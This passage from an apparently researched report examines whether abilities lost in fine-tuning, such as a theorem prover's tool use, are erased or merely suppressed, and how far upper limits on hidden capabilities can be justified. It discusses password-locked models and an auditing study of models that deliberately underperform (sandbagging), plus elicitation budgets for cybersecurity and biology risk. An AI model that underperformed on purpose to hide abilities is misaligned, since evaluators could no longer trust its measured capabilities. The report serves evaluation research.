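| + 18,000 traces | 93.8% | 59.8% | 34 |
| + 120,000 traces | 75.0% | 37.3% | 38 |

By this measure, the damaged prover could barely tell the two situations apart, and retraining restored only part of Qwen3-32B's ability to do so. The values of d are rough because the relevance category has only 16 items, according to EvalScope, so a single item moves d by more than six points. The irrelevance score is more reliable because it is based on 884 items.

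Chung and colleagues think the retrained models call too many tools because every training trace contained a call, so the models had no examples of when not to call one. That probably explains much of the problem, but not why models trained on more traces were more likely to refrain from calling a tool, since all 18,000 traces contained calls too. Training on the same 100 traces 128 times may have reinforced the habit more than training on 18,000 traces once. The study also reports scores for a run with 120,000 traces but doesn't describe where the extra traces came from, which makes the pattern harder to explain.

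Models that were never provers show similar side effects. In the *Hammer* experiments, training a small general model on function calls made it better at calling but worse at recognizing when no function fitted. The researchers corrected this by adding examples from which they had removed the correct function, and the balance was best when these made up about 10% of the training data. *When2Call* (2025) reports that a careless mixture can overcorrect, as randomly pairing tools with unrelated questions made a model too reluctant to call anything.

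The kind of training example also matters. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a model that learned to decline when a tool was absent but still called tools related to the request's topic even when they couldn't do what was asked. Training on these near misses raised its score on the irrelevance items from 75.0% to 89.6%, level with its starting model. Nobody has tried this with Goedel-Prover-V2.

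### Whether the ability was suppressed

Chung and colleagues conclude that training on proofs "suppresses rather than destroys" the ability to use tools. They argue that if training had erased the ability, it would have returned in proportion to the amount of new data, would not have carried over to another call format, and would have left no trace in the damaged model.

The researchers first argue that 100 traces restored about as much tool use as 18,000. This shows that variety mattered little, but the amount of training was similar across runs. Counting repeats, the model saw 12,800 examples in the smallest run, 32,000 in the middle one and 18,000 in the largest. The 100 traces were also among the best available, so a random 100 might have done less. And a capable model might learn to write simple calls from 100 good examples even with no earlier experience. Ruling that out would have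 required training a comparable model with no history of tool use on the same traces, which the researchers did not do.

The argument from call formats is weaker than it sounds. Chung and colleagues describe the training calls as XML and the test calls as JSON, two notations for structured data. But the instructions in their appendix have the model write each call as a JSON object, with a name and arguments, inside a pair of XML-style tags, so the prover practised writing JSON throughout. The prover did carry the notation over to unfamiliar functions, including choosing between them. The traces never taught this, which makes it the best evidence for suppression. It isn't conclusive, because a model that can read function descriptions and write code might work out much of this from the notation alone.

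The third argument relies on the blending experiment, in which models reportedly mentioned tools well before they could call them. The published curves count only calls that the software ran, so they don't show how strong this effect was. The mentions could also have come from the Qwen3-32B weights blended into these models.

The prover could have lost its judgement about when to call a tool while learning proofs or while relearning tools. Before retraining, it made too few calls for anyone to measure that judgement, and the retraining pushed it towards calling. The cause of its weak multi-turn and memory scores is also unclear. Training on proofs may have erased those skills, or traces with one search tool may have been the wrong way to restore them.

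Suppression is the more likely explanation for the loss and recovery of single tool calls. The evidence for a wider ability to act as an agent is weak, and each result comes from one training run.

The abstract that Chung and colleagues have listed at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference gives the same figures as the April version. There appears to be no published replication or reply. The closest independent parallel is the Tajik study, where training on ordinary web text reduced a general model's accuracy on English tool calls from 76.55% to zero. When Saidzoda and colleagues accepted calls in other notations, the score was 35.17% after one pass through the text and 10.34% after two. A change of notation therefore explains some of the loss, but most of it remains, and that remainder grew with further training. They later restored the English score to 77.24%, but the training data included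 about 62,000 English examples of tool use, so many that the recovery doesn't show the model had retained the ability.

Rescoring the damaged prover's saved replies in the same way would take little effort. If many contain sensible tool calls in the wrong notation, that would be much stronger evidence that tool use was suppressed.

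## Whether a lost ability is erased or out of reach

With a hundred examples, Goedel-Prover-V2 recovered most of its ability to make single tool calls, and Chung and colleagues concluded that proof training had only suppressed the ability. Testing that conclusion requires evidence that would be expected if the ability was suppressed but not under other explanations. A lower score after training can have at least three causes.

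A lost ability may be erased, meaning that the weights no longer contain what it needs. It may instead be suppressed, meaning that the weights still contain it but something prevents the model from using it. Or the model may be able to answer the question but misread the prompt as a request for something else, such as a Lean proof. Misreading is a kind of suppression, since it should take little effort to undo, but unlike other kinds, it should be fixable by better wording alone.

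*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives an example of suppression in a toy network. After the network was trained to stop producing one output, the information behind that output remained, but below the threshold for switching on the output unit. Resetting a single number, the unit's bias, to its old value partly restored the output. The study does not establish that language models behave the same way.

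*HyperRepair* (2026) lists explanations that researchers have offered for why a model performs worse while keeping its knowledge, including shifts in topic and style, in the task the model infers, and in the functions a prompt activates. The explanations differ mainly over what blocks the ability.

### What each explanation predicts

The idea of a misread task is associated with a 2024 paper by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan. As Harmon and colleagues summarize it, fine-tuning skews the model's implicit guess about which task it faces and does not erase its abilities. A simple formula, which is an illustration and not taken from that paper, shows how this could lower a score:

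P(right) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(right | task, prompt)

The sum runs over the tasks that the model might take the prompt to be. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that before proof training the model treats the question about how many visitors Jessica expects as conversation 95% of the time and as a request for Lean 5% of the time. It answers correctly 80% of the time when it treats the question as conversation, and never when it treats it as a request for Lean, so its score is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%.

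Now suppose that training on proofs multiplies the odds of the Lean reading by 100, from 5:95 to 500:95. The model then treats the prompt as conversation only 16% of the time and scores 13%, although its reading comprehension has not changed. If the evaluator rewords the prompt to look much less like a Lean exercise, and this divides the odds by 200, they fall to 2.5:95 and the score recovers to 78%. The strategy-selection theory has a similar structure, with solution methods in place of tasks.

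If the ability had been erased, the 80% itself would have fallen, and rewording could not raise the score above whatever remained. Suppression is an intermediate case, because a prompt might or might not get around the blockage.

The explanations also imply different results from retraining. If the model misreads every prompt as a request for a proof, very few examples should correct it, and almost any varied data should work. If the ability is suppressed, unrelated data can help only if it exercises the part that is blocked. If the ability is erased, unrelated data cannot restore it, because cookery questions, for example, don't teach a model how to plan.

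| Test | Erased | Suppressed | Task misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt | No recovery | Partial recovery or none | Large recovery, especially with prompts unlike the training data |
| Brief training on unrelated data | No recovery | Recovery if the data exercises the blocked part | Recovery with almost any varied data |
| Training on the ability itself | As slow as for a model that never had it | Much faster | Faster still |

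Real cases can mix all three. A prover might misread half of its prompts and also have lost some of the knowledge it needs to answer the rest.

### Recovery by changing the prompt

The best evidence from prompting so far is Harmon and colleagues' report that code models recovered after a few worked examples. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) tested a simpler change, adding one instruction to the prompt. GPT-5 had become worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back advice when someone wanted only to be heard. When the prompt told GPT-5 to reflect and validate unless the person asked for advice, its average restraint score from a model judge rose from 5.91 to 9.32 over 30 scenarios.

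The study concludes that GPT-5's default behaviour suppresses an ability it still has. That is probably true, but the same instruction raised the older GPT-4o's score by even more, from 4.13 to 8.33, so the improvement doesn't show what training did to GPT-5. Holding back advice is also closer to an inclination than an ability. When testing a prover, the evaluator should count only how much more rewording the prompt helps it than it helps the model it was trained from.

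### Spurious forgetting

Retraining is a more demanding test because the new examples might teach the ability instead of uncovering it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* by inventing 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university and three other attributes. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them, then taught it to answer questions about the same people. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 people who were not in its earlier training data.

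Within the first 150 steps of that last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then briefly retrained saved copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the copy from the end of the stage.

Facts about one invented person can't be inferred from facts about another, so the model could not have learned the answers to the test questions from the retraining and must have kept them. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular kind of question. The remaining 4% may be real loss.

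Unrelated training sometimes restored a lost ability in a real model too. Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in turn. After the fifth, a set of science questions, the model's score on an earlier finance task fell from 37.06 to zero. After the sixth, a set of arithmetic problems, the finance score rose to 62.41. Arithmetic problems can hardly have taught the model to classify financial statements, so it probably scored zero because its answers were in the wrong form.

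The science score fell from 59.34 to 24.50 during the arithmetic training and was still 23.92 at the end. The experiment doesn't show whether the lost ability was erased or could have been recovered another way.

*How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) describes a similar rebound in models that handle images. After narrow training on counting objects, some of them stopped writing proper captions, then started again after training on questions about pathology images. The evidence is a set of example captions, so it is only suggestive.

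### What freezing layers can and can't show

Zheng and colleagues traced the damage to the lowest layers of the network, nearest the input. In the experiment with invented people, the first 150 steps changed those layers in nearly the same directions as the earlier question training had, which suggests that these steps were undoing that training. Keeping the bottom layers fixed during the new training raised accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%. Mixing in 20% of the old questions instead raised it to 77%.

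They also froze the bottom layer of three released models while training them for one epoch on MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems. The table gives the average score on five tests of general ability, covering knowledge, reasoning, reading and common sense.

| Model | Before | After training | After training with the bottom layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 68.89 | 64.15 | 66.11 |
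| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.15 | 72.55 | 73.18 |
| Mistral-8B-Instruct | 71.97 | 57.42 | 63.96 |

The paper's text gives LLaMA's earlier score as 66.89, but the five scores average 68.89. By the correct average, freezing prevented about 41% of the loss, not the 72% implied by the misprint. Qwen's score did not fall even without freezing.

Freezing weights is useful for developers, but it is weak evidence about erasure because it would protect an ability equally well from being erased or suppressed. The pattern of scores is better evidence. When Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA at four times the learning rate, its general average fell to 22.66. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, it scored 8.81, far below chance. It had presumably stopped answering in a form that the scoring program could read.

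### A borrowed way of reasoning

Another explanation is that training on a different model's answers may replace a model's own habits of reasoning, such as how it lays out steps and when it checks them, with habits it uses badly, while its knowledge survives.

If the ability is out of reach rather than erased, the loss should be large on problems that need long reasoning and small on multiple-choice questions that need only a letter. Starting the reply with a few lines that the original model would have written should reduce the loss, as should brief training on the original model's replies on any subject.

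*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) offers some support. In the study, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-4B each rewrote answers written by GPT-4.1, and a copy of Qwen3.5-4B was trained on each set of rewrites. The copy trained on Qwen3.5-4B's own rewrites kept more of its score on GPQA, the science test, and a stronger teacher did not remove the difference. However, GPT-4.1's rewrites also instilled the intended trait more strongly, so they may have changed the model more in every respect, including its reasoning.

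The explanation doesn't hold everywhere. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on mathematical solutions written by gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model. Qwen's score on a set of competition problems rose from 94.7% to 96.3%. The training moved Qwen only a little towards gpt-oss-120b, which may be why it did no harm.

The reasoning-style explanation leads to a rough prediction about provers. Goedel-Prover-V2's first training examples came from a different prover, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned partly from the reasoning of DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. Goedel-Prover-V2 should therefore have lost more of its old way of reasoning, and a short course of training on Qwen3-32B's ordinary replies should restore more of it. Nobody has tried this.

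### When two criteria disagree

Sheikh's main experiment shows how much the conclusion depends on the test. He trained two copies of the 9-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions. One copy trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the other on 4,480 solutions once each. Both still solved about 95% of the competition problems.

After twenty more updates on everyday instructions, at three times the earlier learning rate, the second copy scored 94.7%, but the repeatedly drilled copy fell to 59.3%. A harsher stage that rewarded bare answers lowered the drilled copy's score to 22.5%. Sheikh opened the model's reasoning section for it every time, so the drops don't come from the model failing to open that section itself.

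Sheikh first tried to recover the loss without training. Whenever the drilled model stopped early or gave no final answer, he appended the word "Wait" and let it continue, up to eight times. This recovered 41% of the extra loss after the instruction stage but only 6.5% after the bare-answer stage. He had decided in advance to count the ability as lost if at least half of the loss remained, which it did.

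He then tried further training. After the instruction stage, one update on 32 new solutions took the drilled model from 59.3% to 84.7%. Five updates closed 98% of the gap to the copy that had seen each solution once. That copy received the same extra training and barely moved. He had fixed a threshold for this test too, and 75% in five updates would count as suppression. Twenty updates on the base model's own replies to chat prompts, with almost no mathematics in them, closed 98% of the gap after the instruction stage and 97% after the bare-answer stage.

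The prompting test suggested that the ability had been erased, while the retraining tests suggested that it was only suppressed. Sheikh accepted the retraining result, which seems right, because the model cannot have learned competition mathematics from a few hundred chat replies. The pattern also fits the reasoning-style explanation, since those replies came from the original model.

Recovery was easier in this experiment because Sheikh trained small add-on matrices, known as LoRA adapters, and left the base model's weights unchanged. A prover whose developers changed all its weights contains no intact copy of the base model.

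*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classes an ability as concealed if some prompt, password or trigger recovers it without changing the weights, and as erased if none does. Under this rule, several methods for making models unlearn dangerous knowledge count as erasure, although the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can bring some of that knowledge back.

This rule makes sense for a model that people can reach only through a company's website, where users can write prompts but can't retrain the model. It is wrong for Goedel-Prover-V2 and other provers with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune them. If an ability returns after training on 160 examples, users effectively have it.

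### When the knowledge does go

Knowledge can disappear for good if training goes on long enough. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand into any of six pairs of lower-level symbols. They then continued training on text that used only three of the six expansions and tracked what happened to the other three.

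The deleted expansions soon fell from half of the models' output to almost nothing. But when they appeared in the prompt, the models still interpreted them correctly and used them to predict what came next. This ability began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues explain the delay by how weights move. At first, every update pushes the weights in much the same direction, away from the unwanted outputs. With a learning rate η, the distance moved after t steps is roughly

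d = ηt

so the time needed to suppress an output is proportional to 1/η. Once the outputs have changed, the remaining updates are mostly noise, which partly cancels out. The distance then grows as

d = η√t

and the time needed to drift far enough to damage the knowledge is proportional to 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would delay suppression tenfold but delay real loss a hundredfold. When the researchers varied the learning rate, both times changed as the formulas predict.

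They found a similar delay in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French long before 100 steps, and its internal representation of French sentences began to break down only after that. The model recovered French at once when they reintroduced it before the breakdown, but relearned it much less readily when they did so afterwards.

This is the clearest evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can erase something, but the models were small and the training only narrowed what they already knew. Tests on two Qwen2.5-Coder models showed the same separation in limited cases. Training a prover on Lean proofs adds a lot of new material, which might speed up or slow the loss.

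Two of the results are relevant to how developers make provers. Strong enough weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights towards zero, sped up the loss of knowledge. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their original values delayed or prevented the loss. Goedel-Prover-V2's developers also pulled its weights back, though all at once, when they averaged it with its starting model, and this may have preserved some knowledge. They removed the KL penalty during RL, which would have had the opposite effect, if any.

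### The relearning test

A relearning test measures how much further training restores a lost ability and compares this with what a control model needs. The control is a model that is as similar as possible but never had the ability. The evaluator chooses a target score in advance, trains both models on the same examples, and tests them along the way on items that are not in the training data. The result is a savings ratio:

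savings ratio = (training the prover needs) / (training the control needs)

A ratio well below 1 means the prover has kept something useful, and the closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger the evidence that the ability was suppressed. A ratio near 1 means having once had the ability no longer helps, which this report defines as erasure. The ratio can exceed 1 if earlier training has made the model harder to teach.

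The amount of training should include repeated examples. Both models should train with several random seeds, because a single run could reach the target early by luck.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) shows why the control matters. The study edited a small model so that it no longer completed a memorized secret. Training directly on the secret restored it in one to three updates, depending on where the edit was, and the unedited model needed two. Without the same count for a model that never held the secret, this fast recovery is weak evidence that the edit only suppressed it, because a short secret is easy to memorize.

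The study also trained the models on other text from the same subject area that did not contain the secret. After 50 updates, the edited model still gave the secret a probability below 0.3%, and a model with random weights stayed below 1.6%. On this test, the edited model looked as if it had never known the secret. But a probe of its internal activity could still recover the secret perfectly, so the test missed knowledge that was there.

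### Finding a fair control

The ideal control for a prover would be a model of the same size, with the same general training and the same training on proofs, that had never learned the ability in question. No such model exists for most abilities that matter, because even a large base model, which has not been trained as an assistant, has been trained on many conversations, plans, arguments and examples of code that calls functions.

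An evaluator can still use two imperfect controls, one with too much knowledge and one with too little. This table uses invented numbers to show how many training examples a prover and the two controls each need to reach the same target score.

| Ability | Prover | Base model that has read about tools | Model with random weights | Savings ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool calls | 800 | 3,200 | 25,600 | 0.25 and 0.03 |
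| Ten-step tasks | 12,000 | 12,800 | 96,000 | 0.94 and 0.13 |

Comparing the prover with the base model understates the prover's savings, because the base model has a head start. Comparing it with a model with random weights overstates them, because that model also has to learn language. The true ratio probably lies between the two. For single tool calls, both ratios are far below 1, so it is safe to conclude that the ability was suppressed. For ten-step tasks, the base-model comparison suggests erasure and the random-weights comparison suggests that the prover kept a great deal, so the test is inconclusive.

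The evidence on Goedel-Prover-V2's tool use lacks a base-model control. That control would be the base version of Qwen3-32B trained on the same 100 traces, if the Qwen team has published a base version.

Proof training might also have made the prover slower to learn anything, which would raise its ratio even for an ability it had kept. To check, the evaluator can invent a skill that no model has seen, such as a made-up notation for calling functions, and teach it to the prover and the control. If the prover needs twice as many examples as the base model to learn the invented skill, its ratio for ten-step tasks should be halved from 0.94 to 0.47, which would suggest that the ability was only partly erased.

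Facts are easier to test than skills, because the design with invented people needs no control model. An evaluator could collect several thousand factual questions that Qwen3-32B answers correctly and Goedel-Prover-V2 does not, retrain the prover on half of them, and test it on the rest. The questions would have to be unrelated, so that learning one answer could not reveal another. If the prover then answered the second half correctly, the facts were still stored in it and the retraining had only restored its ability to answer. If it didn't, the evaluator could run the same short training on a copy of Qwen3-32B to check that the retraining itself had not caused the failure.

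## How far an upper limit on hidden abilities can be justified

A relearning test compares a prover with a control to find out whether the prover kept part of a lost ability. But people who want to run a prover because it is narrow need to know how well it could plan or persuade if someone worked hard to bring out those abilities. For them, it doesn't matter whether retraining restores an old ability or teaches a new one, because the model ends up capable either way.

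### Why a score is a lower limit

Let m stand for a way of testing a model, including the prompt, the number of attempts, the tools and any further training, and let s(m) be the model's score when tested that way. The model's ability is its best score over every possible method:

A = max s(m), over all m

A test gives the score for one method, so apart from sampling error it shows that A is at least that high. To show that A is no higher, an evaluator would have to try every method, and nobody can list them all. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reaches the same conclusion about AI evaluations in general, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found a model's best performance.

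One of their examples is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common kind in a test. Another project then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model's tools and organizes its work. With it, the model exploited 71% of those flaws at the first attempt and all of them over several attempts.

Smaller gaps are common. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a set of programming tasks with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the testing organization METR found that the choice of elicitation mattered much more than the choice of model version on certain agent tasks.

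The effect of one method can also depend on another. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares models answering as plain chatbots with the same models working in a coding-agent environment. The preview versions of DeepSeek V4 did about equally well in both. The final versions, which had much more training as coding agents, did clearly better in the agent environment. The paper offers this only as suggestive evidence, but similarly, a search tool helped Goedel-Prover-V2 only after Chung and colleagues retrained it. An evaluator who tested tools and retraining separately could miss the effect of combining them.

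### Limits within a budget

A weaker claim is easier to test. Let B be a budget that states how many prompts, attempts, tools and how much retraining someone may use. The best score within the budget is

A_B = max s(m), over all m that cost no more than B

A larger budget cannot lower the prover's best score. An upper limit then takes the form "within budget B, the prover scores below T", where the evaluator chooses the threshold T in advance.

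A small budget can greatly improve a model's measured performance. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, on 36 security puzzles written for high-school students. They allowed 8 hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36, and tried five kinds of improvement: more attempts, more steps per attempt, prompts that the model rewrote after each failure, training on its own successful solutions, and workflows that it redesigned itself. The baseline success rate was 58% for a single attempt (pass@1), and the best result was more than 40% higher in relative terms, or above 81%.

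Part of that gain comes from comparing one attempt with many. This is reasonable when an attacker can start over and success is obvious, as with Lean proofs and some puzzles. It makes less sense for persuasion, because a persuader can't restart a conversation with a listener who remembers the last one.

Rewriting the prompt worked better than retrying the same one, so pass@k can understate what a model can do on a small budget. Wei and colleagues sensibly advise evaluators to increase the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and to publish evidence that it has stopped. However, a flat curve shows only that more attempts and steps no longer help the method tested, and a different method might still do much better.

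OpenAI tried a far larger budget before it released gpt-oss, an open model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used RL to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model scored below o3, an older closed model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it led by one point on that test. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its threshold for high risk. Having many copies of the retrained model vote on each answer did not raise the scores further.

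Comparing the scores with o3's makes them easier to interpret. But the result comes from one team's way of spending the money, and that team worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Strictly, it is a lower limit on the performance that a budget of that size can buy.

The table shows what a budgeted claim about a prover's planning might contain. The numbers are invented.

| Part of the claim | What the evaluator specifies |
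|---|---|
| Prompts | 50 wordings, chosen on separate practice problems |
| Attempts | 1,000 per problem |
| Tools | A program that checks each plan and reports the first error |
| Retraining | 1,000 correct plans for SFT, then 100 GPU-hours of RL |
| Limit | The prover solves fewer than 10% of new problems of this kind |

Suppose the evaluator uses the practice problems to find the best combination of these, and with it the prover solves 30 of 500 new problems. That is 6%. Allowing for luck in the choice of problems, the true share could be as high as about 8%, so the test does not refute the claim.

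The evaluator measured 6%, but the claim that nobody could reach 10% with the same budget is a prediction, because there are many more ways to spend 100 GPU-hours than the evaluator tried. Anyone who reaches 10% using only what the table lists would refute it.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on models' internal activity could identify what a request required better than the models could state it. Its limitations section says that this gap was measured with one fixed prompt containing four examples and one program for reading the answers, and that it does not show what the models could never do. Reports on provers could qualify their upper limits in the same way, since careful wording matters as much as the numbers.

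### Password-locked models

A budgeted claim depends on how well the elicitation methods find abilities that a model has. To measure this, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password. They could tell how much each method missed by comparing its score with the model's score when given the password.

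Under their definitions, a model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across typical inputs for a task, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A prompt doesn't count if it supplies the ability, for example by including a French–English dictionary in a test of translating words. An ability is hidden from evaluators if such a prompt exists but they don't know it.

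The main experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and four tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models for many passes over a small number of good demonstrations. In most cases, the demonstrations were correct answers from GPT-4 or a reference set.

| Task | Problems | What good demonstrations recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Often most of the hidden performance after a single demonstration |
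| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | Often most of the hidden performance after a single demonstration |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Fast gains that stayed well below the score with the password |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Most of the hidden performance after a few hundred demonstrations |

Multiple-choice questions probably needed more examples because each answer is a single letter and teaches the model little. The gap on explaining errors nearly closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate. It seems to have arisen because the locked model couldn't copy the reference answers well.

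Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even in models that had a different password for each branch.

The method became unreliable without good demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues tried demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password, and more demonstrations did not help.

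Another experiment used RL, with a reward for each correct answer and no demonstrations. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the performance on writing code and explaining errors. RL did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that was very bad at the subject, because there were few correct answers to reward.

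Real hidden abilities could be harder to find than ones locked behind a password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password is a simple switch, and that their training made the strong behaviour unusually prominent in the model. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of their training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that acquired it later.

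In a newer study with larger models, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, some of which deliberately underperformed. A second team, who did not know which ones these were, tried to identify them. Better prompts did not reliably bring out the missing performance. Training on a single correct demonstration of the tested task brought it out fully in every underperforming model, but training on demonstrations of other tasks did not.

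The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't hiding anything, so a rise was poor evidence that a model had been underperforming. This matters less for an upper limit, because the higher score counts whether the training revealed an ability or taught it.

For a prover, the quality of a limit therefore depends on whether evaluators can get good demonstrations and mark the answers.

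| Ability | Source of good demonstrations | What marks the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Planning software such as LAMA | A plan-checking program |
| Single tool calls | The starting model | A program that checks function calls |
| Forecasting its own proofs | Records of which proofs succeeded | Lean |
| Persuasion | Successful conversations by people and models | People, in large experiments |

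Upper limits on planning and tool use should be the easiest to defend. Limits on persuasion are the hardest, because choosing among several replies made Hackenburg and colleagues' open models more persuasive, while training them on demonstrations barely helped. An evaluator who relied on demonstrations alone would have set the limit on persuasion too low.

Demonstrations are also limited to what people can already do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that fine-tuning can't bring out a skill such as finding kinds of software flaw that people haven't discovered, because there are no examples to train on.

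### What a run of failures shows

Suppose a prover fails at a task 300 times in a row. If its true success rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If a model fails all 300 attempts, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 1%. In general, n failures and no successes give an upper limit of about 3/n.

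Even at a success rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of at least one success. The table gives the same calculation for longer runs of failures.

| Failures in a row | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate | In 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | nearly 100% |
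| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |

To be 95% confident that a user has at most a 5% chance of success, an evaluator needs to see about 58 times as many failures as the user will make attempts, with no successes. For a user who will try 100 times, that means about 5,800 test attempts, which is practical only if a program marks the answers.

The calculation applies only to the setup the evaluator tested. Failed tool calls from the original Goedel-Prover-V2, however many, would not have predicted how well it could call tools after training on 100 examples.

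The upper limit also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. One model might have a 1% chance on every problem, while another always solves one problem in 100 and never solves the rest. Both score about 1% on a single pass through a test. With 100 attempts per problem, the first solves about 63% of the problems and the second still solves 1%. Evaluators can tell the two apart only by making many attempts at each problem.

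Prompts vary in the same way. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the behaviour in question. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A few unusual prompts can account for most of a model's hidden ability, and a small test may include none of them. But Jones and colleagues found a pattern that lets them estimate what a larger set of prompts would contain. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Each time n grows tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks by a roughly constant factor.

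For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 reaches an elicitation probability, Q, of 0.1%, and one in 1,000 reaches 1%. Then −log Q falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the best prompt in 10,000 reaches 4.6% and the best in 100,000 reaches about 13%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each could easily have missed the ability.

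In tests with harmful requests, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they forecast the effectiveness of the single most effective prompt, they underestimated it only 34% of the time, so the errors were usually on the cautious side. But each forecast uses the ten most effective prompts in the test, so it is sensitive to luck, and it assumes that later prompts come from the same source. The method could show how rarely a prover does something as released, but not what the prover would do after retraining.

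### The starting model as a ceiling

The abilities of a prover's starting model are an obvious candidate for an upper limit on the prover's own. If Qwen3-32B can't do something, it seems reasonable that a version trained further only on proofs can't do it either.

The argument fails when training improves abilities it didn't target, as happened with planning on BoxNet and with recognizing tests. None of those models was a prover, but the evidence doesn't rule out similar gains from training on proofs.

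The starting model's score is also only a lower limit on its ability. Training on proofs could make a rare behaviour common without adding any new ability. If the starting model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the prover once in 10, an evaluator who makes a few dozen attempts with each will probably see the ability only in the prover.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes two effects of further training. Elicitation makes behaviours the model could already produce more likely, while creation adds behaviours it couldn't produce before. The paper argues that the type of training doesn't show which has happened. SFT can pass on behaviours from a better model, and RL may only amplify what was already there.

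There is one ceiling that holds, though it is hard to measure. Anyone who has the starting model, the developer's training data and enough money could repeat the proof training and then do whatever they like with the result. If T is the cost of the proof training, then

A_B(prover) ≤ A_(B+T)(starting model)

The prover can outperform its starting model when both have the same budget, but not when the starting model's budget is increased by T, the amount used for proof training. For Goedel-Prover-V2, T covers all of its SFT and RL, so the upper limit allows the starting model a great deal of retraining.

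### When the starting model is public

Goedel-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 all come from models whose weights anyone can download. Someone who wants a model to write persuasive messages can use Qwen3-32B, so an upper limit on Goedel-Prover-V2's ability to write such messages doesn't protect anyone from that person.

For misuse, what matters is how much the prover adds to what people already have. Wallace and colleagues took this approach with gpt-oss, comparing it with open models that were already available, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. They concluded that the release would add at most slightly to what open models could do in biology. They retrained gpt-oss but not the other models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

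An evaluator could give a prover and its starting model the same retraining budget and then test both. If the prover scores no better than the starting model on planning or persuasion, releasing it adds little risk from those abilities, even if both models score high.

An upper limit on the prover's own abilities still matters to whoever runs it. Suppose a company connects a prover to its own software and relies on the prover being unable to plan an attack or talk an employee into something. The public availability of Qwen3-32B doesn't change how safe that system is. The company can also control part of the budget. If nobody can retrain the prover or change its prompt, a limit for the released weights and that prompt may be enough.

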